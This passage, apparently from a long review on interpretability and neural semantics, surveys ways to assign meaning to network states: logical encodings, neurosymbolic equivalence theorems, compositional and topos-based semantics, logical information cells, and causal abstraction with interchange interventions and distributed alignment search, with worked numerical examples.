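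It will almost never be a semantic encoding of L_train, because it also labels unseen pictures, and the training labels don't entail those labels. When d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe a classifier as learning an encoding of its training set, they use "encoding" more loosely than in their definition.

The labels are again the standard of correctness. For example, the network is wrong about picture 7 if L_test contains Cat(c₇) and the network's interpretation makes that formula false.

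But the sentences are only about arrays of brightness values, and nothing in the logic connects the predicate Cat to animals. If the people who labelled the pictures had swapped "cat" and "dog" throughout, the knowledge base would have the same structure, and a network with those two outputs swapped would fit it equally well. This construction also has no predicates to start from when a network is trained without labels.

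Engineers can add general rules to the labels, such as "a picture of a cat still shows a cat after we rotate it". Some rules hold before training starts. If a classifier's last step selects the single highest output, the network satisfies "exactly one label is true" whatever its weights. So a knowledge base can describe a trained network perfectly and still contain nothing the network learned.

### Measuring partial agreement

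Few trained networks satisfy a knowledge base exactly. A fidelity measure assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of network, encoding map, aggregation function and knowledge base. The number is 1 only if the network is a neural model of the knowledge base. Classification accuracy on a dataset is one such measure.

Another is the probability that the network's output is a model of the knowledge base. d'Avila Garcez and Odense give the example of three output neurons that make Y₁ true with probability 0.4, Y₂ with probability 0.6 and Y₃ with probability 0.2. For the knowledge base "Y₁ and Y₂ and not Y₃", and assuming that the outputs are independent, the fidelity is

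0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192.

We could also treat the three numbers as degrees of truth, as in fuzzy logic. "Not Y₃" then has degree 0.8, but fuzzy logic has several rules for "and". If we take the smallest of the three degrees, the fidelity is 0.4. If we multiply them, it is 0.192 again. A third common rule, which combines two degrees a and b into max(0, a + b − 1), gives 0. The same outputs can therefore agree with the same sentence moderately, slightly or not at all, depending on the rule, so we learn little from a fidelity figure unless we know how it was computed.

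Engineers often add a fidelity measure to the training objective, which pushes the network towards obeying the rules. Even a fidelity of 1 doesn't show that the atoms mean what the engineers intended, because a network can satisfy the rules with outputs that mean something else. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

### Which networks match which logics

We can easily show that a network encodes some knowledge base. If all its neurons are visible and take the values 0 and 1, we can write each limit state as a conjunction, such as "A and not B and C", and join the conjunctions with "or". Under union, the network is a semantic encoding of the resulting sentence. But the sentence only lists the limit states, so it adds no explanation. A useful correspondence has to use a logic that suits the network.

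Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove a full equivalence for a limited class of networks. Every feed-forward network with 0/1 neurons and positive weights has an equivalent logic program without negation or circular rules, and every such program has an equivalent network. To construct the program, they go through the network's states and write a rule each time a neuron switches on, with the active inputs as its conditions. A neuron with ten inputs can produce up to 1,024 rules, so the program may be no easier to read than the weights.

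Gadi Pinkas's classic result matches Hopfield networks with penalty logic. In a Hopfield network, the connection between two neurons has the same weight in both directions, no neuron connects to itself, and the neurons update one at a time. Each state has an energy that no update can increase, so the network eventually reaches a local minimum of the energy. In penalty logic, each sentence in a knowledge base has a penalty, which an interpretation incurs by violating the sentence. The models are the interpretations with the lowest total penalty, so even a contradictory knowledge base has models. According to Odense and d'Avila Garcez, every Hopfield network's energy function corresponds to the penalties of some knowledge base, and every knowledge base corresponds to some network, possibly one with hidden units.

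This is a correspondence in both directions, but between energies and costs. It doesn't give semantic equivalence, because a network can get stuck. Suppose that violating "A if and only if B" costs 3 and violating "A" costs 1. The total costs are:

| A | B | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0 |
| false | false | 1 |
| true | false | 3 |
| false | true | 4 |

The only model has both atoms true. The corresponding network has a connection of weight 6 between its two neurons, a bias of −2 on A and a bias of −3 on B. If both neurons start off, switching on either one alone would raise the penalty from 1 to 3 or 4, so the network stays there. The state (0, 0) is thus a limit state but not a model, and the network isn't even a neural model of the knowledge base, though it does encode the weaker "A if and only if B". Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore prove the encoding only for Hopfield networks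 that always reach a global minimum. Adding randomness to the updates can guarantee reaching one in theory, but it takes far too long in practice.

Barceló and colleagues (2020) relate graph neural networks to a logic that has only two variables but can express counts, such as "at least five nodes are blue". These networks take data made of nodes and links, such as a molecule, and each layer combines every node's vector with those of its neighbours. In the version of the result that Odense and d'Avila Garcez give, graph networks can compute every yes-or-no classification of nodes that this logic can express, as long as each layer also receives a summary of the whole graph. Without the summary, they can compute every classification that a smaller logic can express, whose quantifiers range only over a node's neighbours.

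Although these statements give a network for each formula, some networks compute functions that no formula in the logic can express. For example, a graph network could add 1 for each blue neighbour, subtract 1 for each red neighbour and answer yes if the total is above zero. A formula in this logic can only compare counts with fixed numbers such as five, so no single formula matches the network's answers on graphs of every size.

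For transformers, the networks behind current language models, the proof runs in the opposite direction. A transformer reads a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each position collects a weighted average of information from other positions, a process called attention. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, study transformers that classify a string as 1 or 0. They prove that each one has an equivalent sentence in FO(M), which is first-order logic with an added majority quantifier. Variables range over positions in the string, and M i. φ(i) is true if φ holds at half or more of the positions. One of their sentences is

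M i. a(i) ∧ M j. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k, ℓ (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k).

In words, at least half of the tokens are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a. The sentence is true of aaaabbbb. It is false of aaabbbbb, which has too few a's, and of baaaabbb, which has a b before the a's.

The theorem assumes that the precision of the transformer's arithmetic can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. An earlier theorem by Chiang and colleagues assumed fixed precision, but Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-precision transformer can't spread its attention evenly over very long inputs. Their proof covers only a single pass through the network, so it doesn't cover a transformer that adds its output to its input and runs again, as chatbots do when they write.

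Merrill and Sabharwal note that the result holds in only one direction. Every transformer of this kind has an equivalent sentence in the logic, but they believe that many sentences have no equivalent transformer, and they left an exact match as an open problem. Odense and d'Avila Garcez are therefore right that each transformer is a semantic encoding of a knowledge base in this logic. But the later survey overstates the Hopfield, graph and transformer results by listing them all as equivalences.

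An exact match also depends on which idealised transformer we choose. Hard attention selects the highest-scoring positions instead of taking a weighted average, as soft attention does. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), ordinary first-order logic captures transformers with hard attention but is too weak for those with soft attention. To model soft attention, the paper uses a quantifier that is true when a condition holds for a majority of pairs of positions.

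The transformer theorem does little to explain meaning. The logic's atoms are statements such as "the token at position 5 is a", so the sentence for a spam filter would specify which strings the filter blocks without mentioning spam, and it might be too long to read. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that the output of any such transformer on any input is one binary digit of the result of dividing one integer by another, but this doesn't mean that a spam filter is about division. They speculate that FO(M) could serve as a language for programs extracted from transformers, since each part of a sentence is itself a condition on the input.

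### One network, every knowledge base

All of these results restrict the encoding map. Odense and d'Avila Garcez show that if the map only has to ignore hidden units, a network can be a semantic encoding of any knowledge base. For example, the first network above has four neurons and a single stable state, (1, 0, 1, 1). If we map that state to the set of models of the rules of chess, and map all the other states however we like, then M_N = M_L. The network is then a semantic encoding of the rules of chess, and a different map would make it an encoding of the rules of draughts.

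They recognise this as Putnam's problem, and the later survey compares it to Searle's wall. Chalmers's reply to Putnam doesn't help here, because the network would reach its stable state from any starting point. Aaronson's diagnosis fits much better, since anyone who can write down this map must already have the rules of chess.

They answer that the map should be natural and preserve some structure that the network and the logic share. One way to do this is to pair atoms with neurons. Another is to require continuity, so that a small change of state makes only a small change to the interpretation. They don't include any such condition in the definition, because what counts as natural varies with the logic and the network.

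In the survey, d'Avila Garcez and Odense look for a better criterion in the data and in learning. They borrow from philosophers who argue that a computation explains a brain only if it benefits the organism. By analogy, an encoding is of interest if it affects how well the network can learn its dataset. Distributed-atoms maps have an advantage here because the objects in the logic are the network's own inputs.

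They also give an example of how background knowledge could help learning. Suppose that training on the labels alone leads to the correct interpretation 20% of the time, and to some interpretation that obeys a true piece of background knowledge 50% of the time. If adding the knowledge simply eliminates the interpretations that violate it, the chance of reaching the correct one rises to 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. They concede that real training may not work this way, since an added rule can change the course of training unpredictably and might even make the correct interpretation less likely.

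The chess map would probably fail this test. If we redraw it to suit each new network, fidelity is always 1, so training can't improve it. If we keep it fixed, training can only hold the network in a state we picked arbitrarily. But usefulness for learning doesn't distinguish between the twin encodings with true and false reversed, because both rule out the same behaviour.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense admit that nobody has yet found general conditions under which an encoding map is relevant to a dataset. For modal logic, which deals with necessity and possibility, researchers haven't agreed on how to define the map. For higher-order logic, which quantifies over properties as well as objects, the two know of no formal attempt to encode it in a network. The gap matters even in the simplest logic, where reading a unit as "oak" and reading it as "bears acorns" can help learning equally.

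## Meaning composed from the parts of the architecture

A semantic encoding assigns meanings to the states a network settles into, but not to its hidden units. We could instead try to compose meaning from the network's components, as we do with sentences. People understand "the judge hid an acorn in the piano" the first time they hear it because they know the words and how English combines them. According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its structure and the meanings of its parts. If the principle held for networks, we could establish what a few parts stand for and work out the meanings of the larger structures they form.

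In 2020 the philosopher Ryan Nefdt raised a puzzle about this idea: a deep network has no obvious meaningful parts. The words that make up a sentence already have meanings, but the weights, units and layers that make up a network don't.

Potts (2018), in *A case for deep learning in semantics*, gives a small example in which the parts seem clear at first. Each word is a vector of two numbers, one for how positive the word is and one for how intense. "Terrible" is (−1, 1) and "not" is (−0.1, 0.1). To combine them, we join the two vectors into a list of four numbers, multiply it by a matrix W, and apply the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. With the values that Potts chose for W, this gives

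positivity: tanh(−0.1 × 0.06 + 0.1 × (−0.14) − 1 × 1.24 + 1 × 0.02) = tanh(−1.24) ≈ −0.85

intensity: tanh(−0.1 × 0.32 + 0.1 × (−0.53) − 1 × 0 + 1 × 1.06) = tanh(0.975) ≈ 0.75

So "not terrible" is slightly less negative and less intense than "terrible". The calculation is compositional, because it uses only the two words and a fixed rule. But every combination of words uses W, and in a real system training would set W's values from the whole dataset. Potts suggests that W, rather than the vector for "not", may contain the main effect of negation. This example supports his suggestion, because replacing the vector for "not" with (0, 0) gives (−0.84, 0.79), so W and tanh produce most of the softening without it.

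Potts also remarks that we can make almost any analysis compositional if we try hard enough. For example, the truth of "Alba is an oak" still follows from its parts after Putnam's reshuffling of the tree names. Compositionality restricts how the meanings of parts combine, but we still have to decide what the parts mean.

### Properties for positions, referents for vectors

A transformer keeps a vector for each token and changes it step by step. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026) treats the whole vector as referring to an object and each position in it as standing for a property. In a transformer, the object is the token, so the vector for "oak" refers to the word in the sentence, not to a tree. That vector might start with 0.9 in a position that stands for "plant" and 0.1 in one that stands for "plural".

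The weights don't refer to anything. Instead, each entry in a weight matrix has a property that determines what happens to the property of the input:

- If the entry has an ordinary property Q, then Q replaces the input's property.
- If the entry has a special preserving mark, the input's property stays as it is.
- If several contributions reach the same output position, their properties combine. Two copies of one property give that property again, while two different properties give a new one.

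The operation on properties accompanies the usual weighted sum. Suppose the inputs are 0.8 for "has bark" and 0.6 for "has leaves", both weights are 0.5, and both entries have the property "is a tree". The output is then 0.7 for "is a tree". Giunti and Garavaglia call this pairing of a numerical operation with an operation on properties a transforming concept.

They apply the scheme to attention. An attention head computes query, key and value vectors for every token. To update "its" in "the oak dropped its acorns", the head takes the dot product of the query for "its" and each token's key to get a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, usually with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. Suppose "oak" has a weight of 0.8 and "dropped" has 0.2, and the first entry of every value vector stands for "plant". If that entry is 0.9 for "oak"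 and 0.1 for "dropped", the first entry of the output is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Giunti and Garavaglia assign meanings to these steps as follows.

1. A given position stands for the same property in every token's key vector. The same holds for queries and for values.
2. When the head compares a query with the keys, the key properties replace the query properties and combine into a single property, A. Every score from this head is a value of A, and each comes from the "point of view" of a different token.
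3. Softmax changes the scores but not their property.
4. In the averaging step, the value properties replace A. Combining "plant" with "plant" gives "plant", so the first position of the output stands for "plant" as well.
5. The output still refers to "its", although most of the 0.74 came from "oak".

None of this depends on softmax or ordinary multiplication, so the assignment would survive if engineers put other functions in the same roles.

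A residual connection adds the output o of a module, such as a set of attention heads, to the vector x that went into it. Addition is symmetric, but Giunti and Garavaglia assign meaning to the sum asymmetrically. They treat x as the input and o as the parameter, so o's properties replace x's. If the first position of x stands for "plant" and the first position of o stands for "subject of the sentence", the first position of x + o stands for "subject of the sentence".

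Oddly, this means that if the first number in o is 0, the addition leaves the first number in x the same, but that number now stands for something else. We can avoid this by giving x and o the same properties, which Giunti and Garavaglia allow, but the arithmetic doesn't require it.

The arithmetic puts few limits on the meanings we assign. Under their rules, we can assign any ordinary property to a weight that is an ordinary number, even if the number is 0. We could therefore relabel "plant" as "weapon" throughout the attention example and still satisfy every condition. Giunti and Garavaglia accept this, noting that fixing all the numerical operations leaves open which objects and properties we use and how we assign them.

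This is why they hold that formal interpretation doesn't create content. They separate the question of which meanings we assign, and how these fit together, from the question of when a state really stands for what we have assigned to it. What makes it stand for that thing is a third question. Writing "position 1 stands for plant" doesn't explain why it stands for plants rather than weapons. They answer only the first question, because they think we should know exactly what a theory of content has to explain before we look for one. That is reasonable, but it means that their semantics takes meanings as an input and keeps track of them, and doesn't determine which ones to put in.

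### A diagram and its labels

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) generalize the same separation in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI). They describe a model as a diagram and an implementation. In the diagram, wires are variables and boxes are processes. The implementation gives each wire a set of values and each box a computation. An interpretation is a separate mapping from the variables, processes and values to "human-friendly" terms. It can be partial, so some wires may have no label.

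One example from Tull and colleagues has five variables, Se, Sp, R, W and Sl. They intend the garden reading, but the numbers here are made up for illustration. Suppose Se takes the values 1 to 4 and the four processes compute the functions below.

| Process | Function | Garden reading | Shop reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| f: Se → Sp | 1 if Se = 3, otherwise 0 | the sprinkler is on in summer | the discount is on in the third quarter |
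| g: Se → R | 4, 2, 1, 3 for Se = 1, 2, 3, 4 | average rainfall (mm) | regular orders (hundreds) |
| h: Sp and R → W | R + 2 × Sp | water on the ground (mm) | all orders (hundreds) |
| k: W → Sl | W ÷ 5, up to 1 | slipperiness of the floor | share of stock sold |

If Se = 3, then Sp = 1, R = 1, W = 1 + 2 = 3 and Sl = 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. These values could mean that in summer, the sprinkler runs, there is 3 mm of water on the ground and the floor is fairly slippery. They could also mean that in the third quarter, the shop runs a discount, receives 300 orders and sells 60% of its stock.

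Tull and colleagues require an interpretation to match the wiring, so the label for h must describe a process that turns whatever Sp and R stand for into whatever W stands for. Each value's label must also fit the label of its variable. Both readings meet these conditions. They write that "An interpretation is extra data", and they leave it to the user to decide which terms are meaningful.

Once we have the right labels, the diagram supports explanations that we couldn't get from inputs and outputs alone. For example, it shows that rain affects slipperiness only through the water on the ground. We can also replace one process and run the rest. If we disconnect the sprinkler by making f always return 0, slipperiness in summer falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Tull and colleagues call this kind of replacement diagram surgery, and it generalises the interventions used in causal abstraction.

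A stronger kind of explanation uses equations between diagrams. Suppose a model is given the facts that Alice is with Bob and Bob is in the garden, and is asked where Alice is. If its components satisfy the rule "when X is with Y, the answer for X is the answer for Y", we can replace the question about Alice with one about Bob and prove that the model will answer "the garden". Researchers can find such equations after training, encourage them during training or build them into the model. If the component labelled "with" broke the rule, we would have good reason to think the label was wrong. But we can't use the equations to determine which component means "garden" and which means "kitchen", because every equation still holds if we swap the two labels throughout.

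Most trained networks don't come with labels for their internal parts, so Tull and colleagues would prefer engineers to build models whose components are meaningful by design, such as language models that follow the grammar of each sentence. They say it is a difficult open problem how far a system could learn such a structure from data. So in the models they favour, the meanings come largely from the designers.

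They also warn against confusing a model with the world. Even if the garden reading is correct, the diagram shows only how the model gets from season to slipperiness. The real floor might be slippery because of moss. Without this distinction, we couldn't say the model was wrong about the floor.

### A language for each layer

Belfiore and Bennequin (2021), in *Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks*, attach languages to whole layers. They start with the set of activity patterns that each layer can have, and the functions by which the weights turn a pattern in one layer into a pattern in the next. These sets and functions form a single object in a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic, where a statement can have truth values other than true and false.

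If the layers form a simple chain, a statement's truth value marks how far along the chain it becomes true. In a chain of three layers, a statement at the first layer can be true from the first layer onwards, from the second onwards, only at the third, or nowhere. At the last layer, a statement can only be true or false. Belfiore and Bennequin connect this with how a network's answer becomes more definite towards the output.

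These truth values depend only on the network's wiring. A three-layer chain has the same four truth values whether it has learned to recognise oaks or has random weights. To get meanings, Belfiore and Bennequin add a language to each layer, with rules for reasoning in it. They build each language on the layer's symmetries. For example, many image networks treat a cat on the left of a picture like a cat on the right.

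A theory is a set of sentences in one of these languages. Suppose a network sorts pictures of trees into oaks, beeches and pines. For one picture, the theory at an early layer might contain only "not a pine". A later layer might add "not a beech", which leaves "oak". Belfiore and Bennequin work out conditions under which theories can pass forward through the network and statements can pass back, so that we can compare what different layers establish about the answer.

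They describe their text as part analysis and part conjecture, and leave much of the work on suitable languages for later. The topos determines how statements at different layers relate to each other, but not whether a given statement is about pines.

### Cells that rule things out

Experiments on small networks come closer to deriving meanings. In *Logical Information Cells I*, Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021) began by reproducing a model of neurons in monkeys. The network receives signals that depend on the angle of a movement and on whether the eye, the hand or both made it, and it has to identify which of these three cases occurred. After training the network, the researchers compared the activity of each hidden unit, which they call a cell, across the three cases.

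Some cells had almost the same activity whenever a particular actor moved, whatever the angle. Suppose a cell's activity is always close to 1 when the eye acts alone. If its activity is 0.2, we can rule out the eye alone, so the answer must be the hand or both. If its activity is 1, we can't conclude that the eye acted, because the hand alone might also produce a 1. If a second cell rules out the hand alone, the answer must be both. Belfiore and colleagues define the information in a layer as the set of statements that its activity lets us prove or disprove in this way.

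With one hidden layer, the network already performed well and had a few such cells. With a second hidden layer, the activities became almost discrete and the cells ruled out a greater variety of things. A single cell generally wasn't enough to determine the answer, but a group of cells could be, and the answers deduced from these groups were correct in every case the researchers checked.

The second task used one-dimensional pictures of coloured bars. The network had to classify two bars as separate, partly overlapping, or one inside the other. It performed well with one or two hidden layers, but the researchers couldn't find clear logic in its cells. With two layers, it seemed to be doing something like Fourier analysis, which breaks a signal into waves. With three hidden layers, clear logical cells appeared. The network also distinguished the bars by length, although the task didn't require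 this. Length helped because a long bar can't fit inside a short one.

In both tasks, the error was about 1% with one hidden layer and stayed there as the researchers added more layers. A network can therefore perform well without states that we can read as statements, and two equally accurate networks may differ in how readable their states are.

Belfiore and colleagues also tested whether the network's weights fit this reading. They took groups of three cells that could settle every case, multiplied a table of what the cells rule out by the cells' weights, and recovered the correct classification. They conclude that the weights "precisely perform the proofs". That claim seems too strong, since a weighted sum can give the right answer without following the steps of a proof. But the result is decent evidence that what the cells rule out matters to the output, because three cells from a whole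 layer might easily not have been enough.

Unlike the other approaches, this one lets us measure what a hidden state means instead of stipulating it. But the measurement depends on several things from outside the network. The labels "eye", "hand" and "both" came with the data, and we could swap "eye" and "hand" as freely as "cat" and "dog". The researchers also chose which statements to test. They admit that this choice affects the results and that testing every possible statement is impractical. With only 30 different inputs, there are 2³⁰ (more than a billion) ways to divide them into cases where a statement is true and cases where it is false. The researchers also adjusted the steepness of the cells' transfer function to make the activities more discrete.

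The discreteness also faded in harder tasks. When the network had to describe the complete arrangement of three coloured bars, its cells behaved more like estimates of probability. The groups still made good decisions, but the researchers had to choose a threshold to read the cells as statements.

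## Meaning as role in a causal model

Belfiore and colleagues worked out what a cell meant by recording its activity in different cases. We can also change the activity and see how the output changes. If some units stand for "these two objects are the same", forcing them into the state they take for two different objects should make the network answer as if the objects were different. Causal theories of meaning start from this idea. They match the network to a simpler causal model of the same computation, whose variables we already understand, and give each matched state the meaning of its variable.

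### Swapping one state for another

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose we guess that a group of units, L, holds x + y, and that the network adds z later. We run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record L's activations. Then we run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replace L's activations with the recorded ones. This replacement is called an interchange intervention. If the guess is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L held only x, the output would change to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if L had no effect, it would stay at 6.

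A probe, which is a small model trained to read a named property from a network's internal states, can't make these distinctions. Because it relies on correlation, it can succeed on units that don't affect the rest of the network. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. Knowing which inputs activate a unit doesn't settle what it stands for, and interchange interventions help by testing whether the network uses the unit. If a hidden unit is active for exactly the oaks, but swapping its activation never changes anything, it doesn't stand for anything the network uses.

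### When an algorithm abstracts a network

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. A network is a causal model with one variable for each unit, and we can write most algorithms as causal models too. To intervene on a variable, we replace its mechanism with a fixed value and recompute the variables that depend on it.

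An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if the two respond to matching interventions in matching ways:

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. The map τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω covers, so a match on one actual run, like the one Putnam found for his rock, isn't enough.

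In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units, and the groups don't overlap. A separate map for each group turns its activations into a value of the variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such alignment amounts to dropping some units, merging the rest into groups, and merging each group's many activation patterns into a few values.

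Their main example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have used to test abstract reasoning in children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the objects in the first pair match, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and the last step checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

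Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a simplified hand-built network for the task. Its first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₃ + h₄. The remaining layers compute

y = max(0, |u − v| − 0.99(u + v))

and the answer is "yes" if y = 0. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), where only the second pair matches, u = 1, v = 0 and y = 0.01, so the answer is "no".

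The natural alignment matches B₁ with h₁ and h₂ together. Its score, the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching swaps. If each of the four input values is 0 or 1, there are 16 possible inputs and 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of base and source. Swapping both units makes u equal to 0 when the source's first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't, which is what the algorithm requires. The network and the algorithm agree in all 256 cases, so the IIA is 100%. It is also 100% for B₂ and for swapping both variables at once.

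Now suppose that we match B₁ with h₁ alone. The swap copies h₁ from the source but leaves h₂ as it was in the base. The second pair makes no difference to whether network and algorithm agree, so we only need to consider the first pairs:

| First pair in the source | Copied h₁ | First pairs in the base for which the outputs agree |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 of 4 |
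| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 of 4 |

The total is 11 of 16, an IIA of 68.75%. Swapping a unit with no effect would score 50%, because half the time the base and source pairs are both same or both different. An alignment that captures only half of a variable can therefore score well above chance.

### Distributed alignment search

Training rarely produces a network this tidy. It usually spreads each variable over many units, and each unit contributes to several variables. Consider a network that computes AND from inputs of 0 and 1:

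h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The network is always right, but neither hidden unit stands for one input. If h₁ stood for x₁, copying its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should make the output true. The copy raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60, but the total is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false.

The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°, so rotating it back recovers x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first of these coordinates and then rotating by 20° again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the output becomes true.

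This toy example comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. For larger networks, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so they learn it using a method called distributed alignment search.

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions for each of the algorithm's variables.
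2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R.
3. Split the rotated vectors into subspaces, one for each variable and one for whatever is left over. Replace the base's numbers in one variable's subspace with the source's.
4. Rotate back and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring the two closer.

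For a single source, the new activation vector is

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

where P₁ keeps the coordinates in the variable's subspace and P₀ keeps all the others. Only R changes during the search, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. Engineers can also do the reverse. They can choose the alignment first and train the network to fit it, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes.

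The restriction to rotations is important. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no restriction on the map, almost any network that solves a task aligns with any algorithm for that task.

### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality, using a random vector for each object. It was perfect even on objects it had not seen in training. They then ran the search for three algorithms, all of which also solve the task perfectly. One computes both equalities. Another computes the first equality and does the rest in a single step. The last merely copies the first object and leaves all the work to the final step. With 16 units in each layer and 8 dimensions for each variable, the IIAs were:

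| Algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| First equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Copy of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the same swaps the researchers used to train the rotation, so the scores may be slightly too high. Without a learned rotation, the best alignments they found for both equalities scored 0.60 with one search method and 0.73 with the other.

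The result bears on Putnam's claim that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that behaviour. The three algorithms behave identically, but swapping states inside the network produced scores for the first and last that differed by almost the maximum possible. The middle row shows that a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Its 0.90 is probably a failure of the search, because a rotation that works for both equalities also works for the first alone if we never swap the second variable.

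In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 12 layers, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "a man is talking to someone in a car", because taxis are cars. Negation reverses the pattern, so "the people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail "the people are not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. The IIA was 1.00 in layer 9 with 256 dimensions for each variable.

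This result is consistent with a state that means "the first word entails the second", but also with one that stores the two words, because a swap that replaces both words also replaces the relation between them. Geiger and colleagues searched inside the state with a second rotation and found that they could split it almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 0.98. They concluded that it stored the words, not the relation. When they tried to find the first object inside the equality network's state for "the first pair is the same", they scored only 0.51, so that network does seem to have discarded the objects and kept the relation. The comparison is good evidence that the search can find states with an abstract meaning, and that a perfect IIA doesn't show how fine-grained a state's meaning is.

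Geiger and colleagues also applied the search to untrained networks with random weights, which answered the equality task at chance. The IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They conclude that the search can't build new behaviour out of random structure, but the results seem to support this only for small networks. A high score from a very wide layer seems to need comparison with the score from a random network of the same size.

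### How a state inherits its content

Geiger, Harding and Icard use these methods to answer Chalmers's general question of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. They hold that explaining a behaviour means identifying what makes a difference to it, so that we can say what would happen if things were different and, at least in principle, control it. A computational explanation uses an algorithm to identify what makes the difference. It works only if the counterfactuals that hold for the algorithm also hold for the system, which causal abstraction guarantees.

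They therefore say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after some change of coordinates, such as a rotation. This definition keeps Chalmers's requirement that the system's causal structure match the algorithm's, but drops his requirement that every component have its own physical region.

They then turn from implementation to meaning. They say that if the third and fourth objects in the equality task are faces, B₂ represents "the two faces have the same expression" because it meets three conditions. Its value carries information about whether the expressions match, the algorithm uses this information to get the right answer, and the value can be wrong. For example, if both faces are smiling and we force B₂ to "different", the output will be wrong too.

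In the hand-built network, h₃ and h₄ together play the role of B₂, so they inherit its content and jointly stand for "the same expression". Neither unit has this content alone. *Causal Abstraction* gives a formal recipe for assigning the content. We run the network and the algorithm on the same input and pair the state of the units with the value of B₂. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both put h₃ and h₄ in the state (0, 0), so that state means "same", while the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) mean "different". If two inputs led to the same state but different values of B₂, the pairing would be inconsistent, and the units couldn't stand for B₂.

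Content can belong to something stranger than a group of units. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with two intermediate variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ computes whether the first pair is the same, but nothing uses the result, so changing D₁ doesn't affect the output. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Even so, we can translate this circuit into the usual algorithm by letting B₁ be D₁ and B₂ be "D₁ and D₂ agree". To make the circuit act as if the first pair were different, we have to set D₁ to 0 and rewire D₂ to compute whether the second pair differs.

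They accept that this circuit implements the algorithm, and that an operation we could perform on the circuit represents "the first pair is the same". This is far from the usual idea of an internal state. They recognise that many people will feel the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm, but think this feeling is about which explanations are good.

They hold that a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces in the way the algorithm describes, and can tell up from down, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If she can't, her internal state stood at best for sameness among shapes and faces, not for sameness in general. Similarly, a network's perfect IIA on one set of inputs supports the interpretation only for inputs of that kind.

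### Errors when the match is imperfect

Forcing B₂ to the wrong value produces an artificial error, because the experimenter causes it. A theory of meaning should also allow for mistakes that a network makes on its own. Suppose a trained network matches the algorithm in 98% of swaps, and most of the failures occur when one face is smiling and the other is smirking. These faces put the network in the state it is normally in when expressions match, and it gives the wrong answer. The natural description is that the network misrepresents a smile and a smirk as the same expression.

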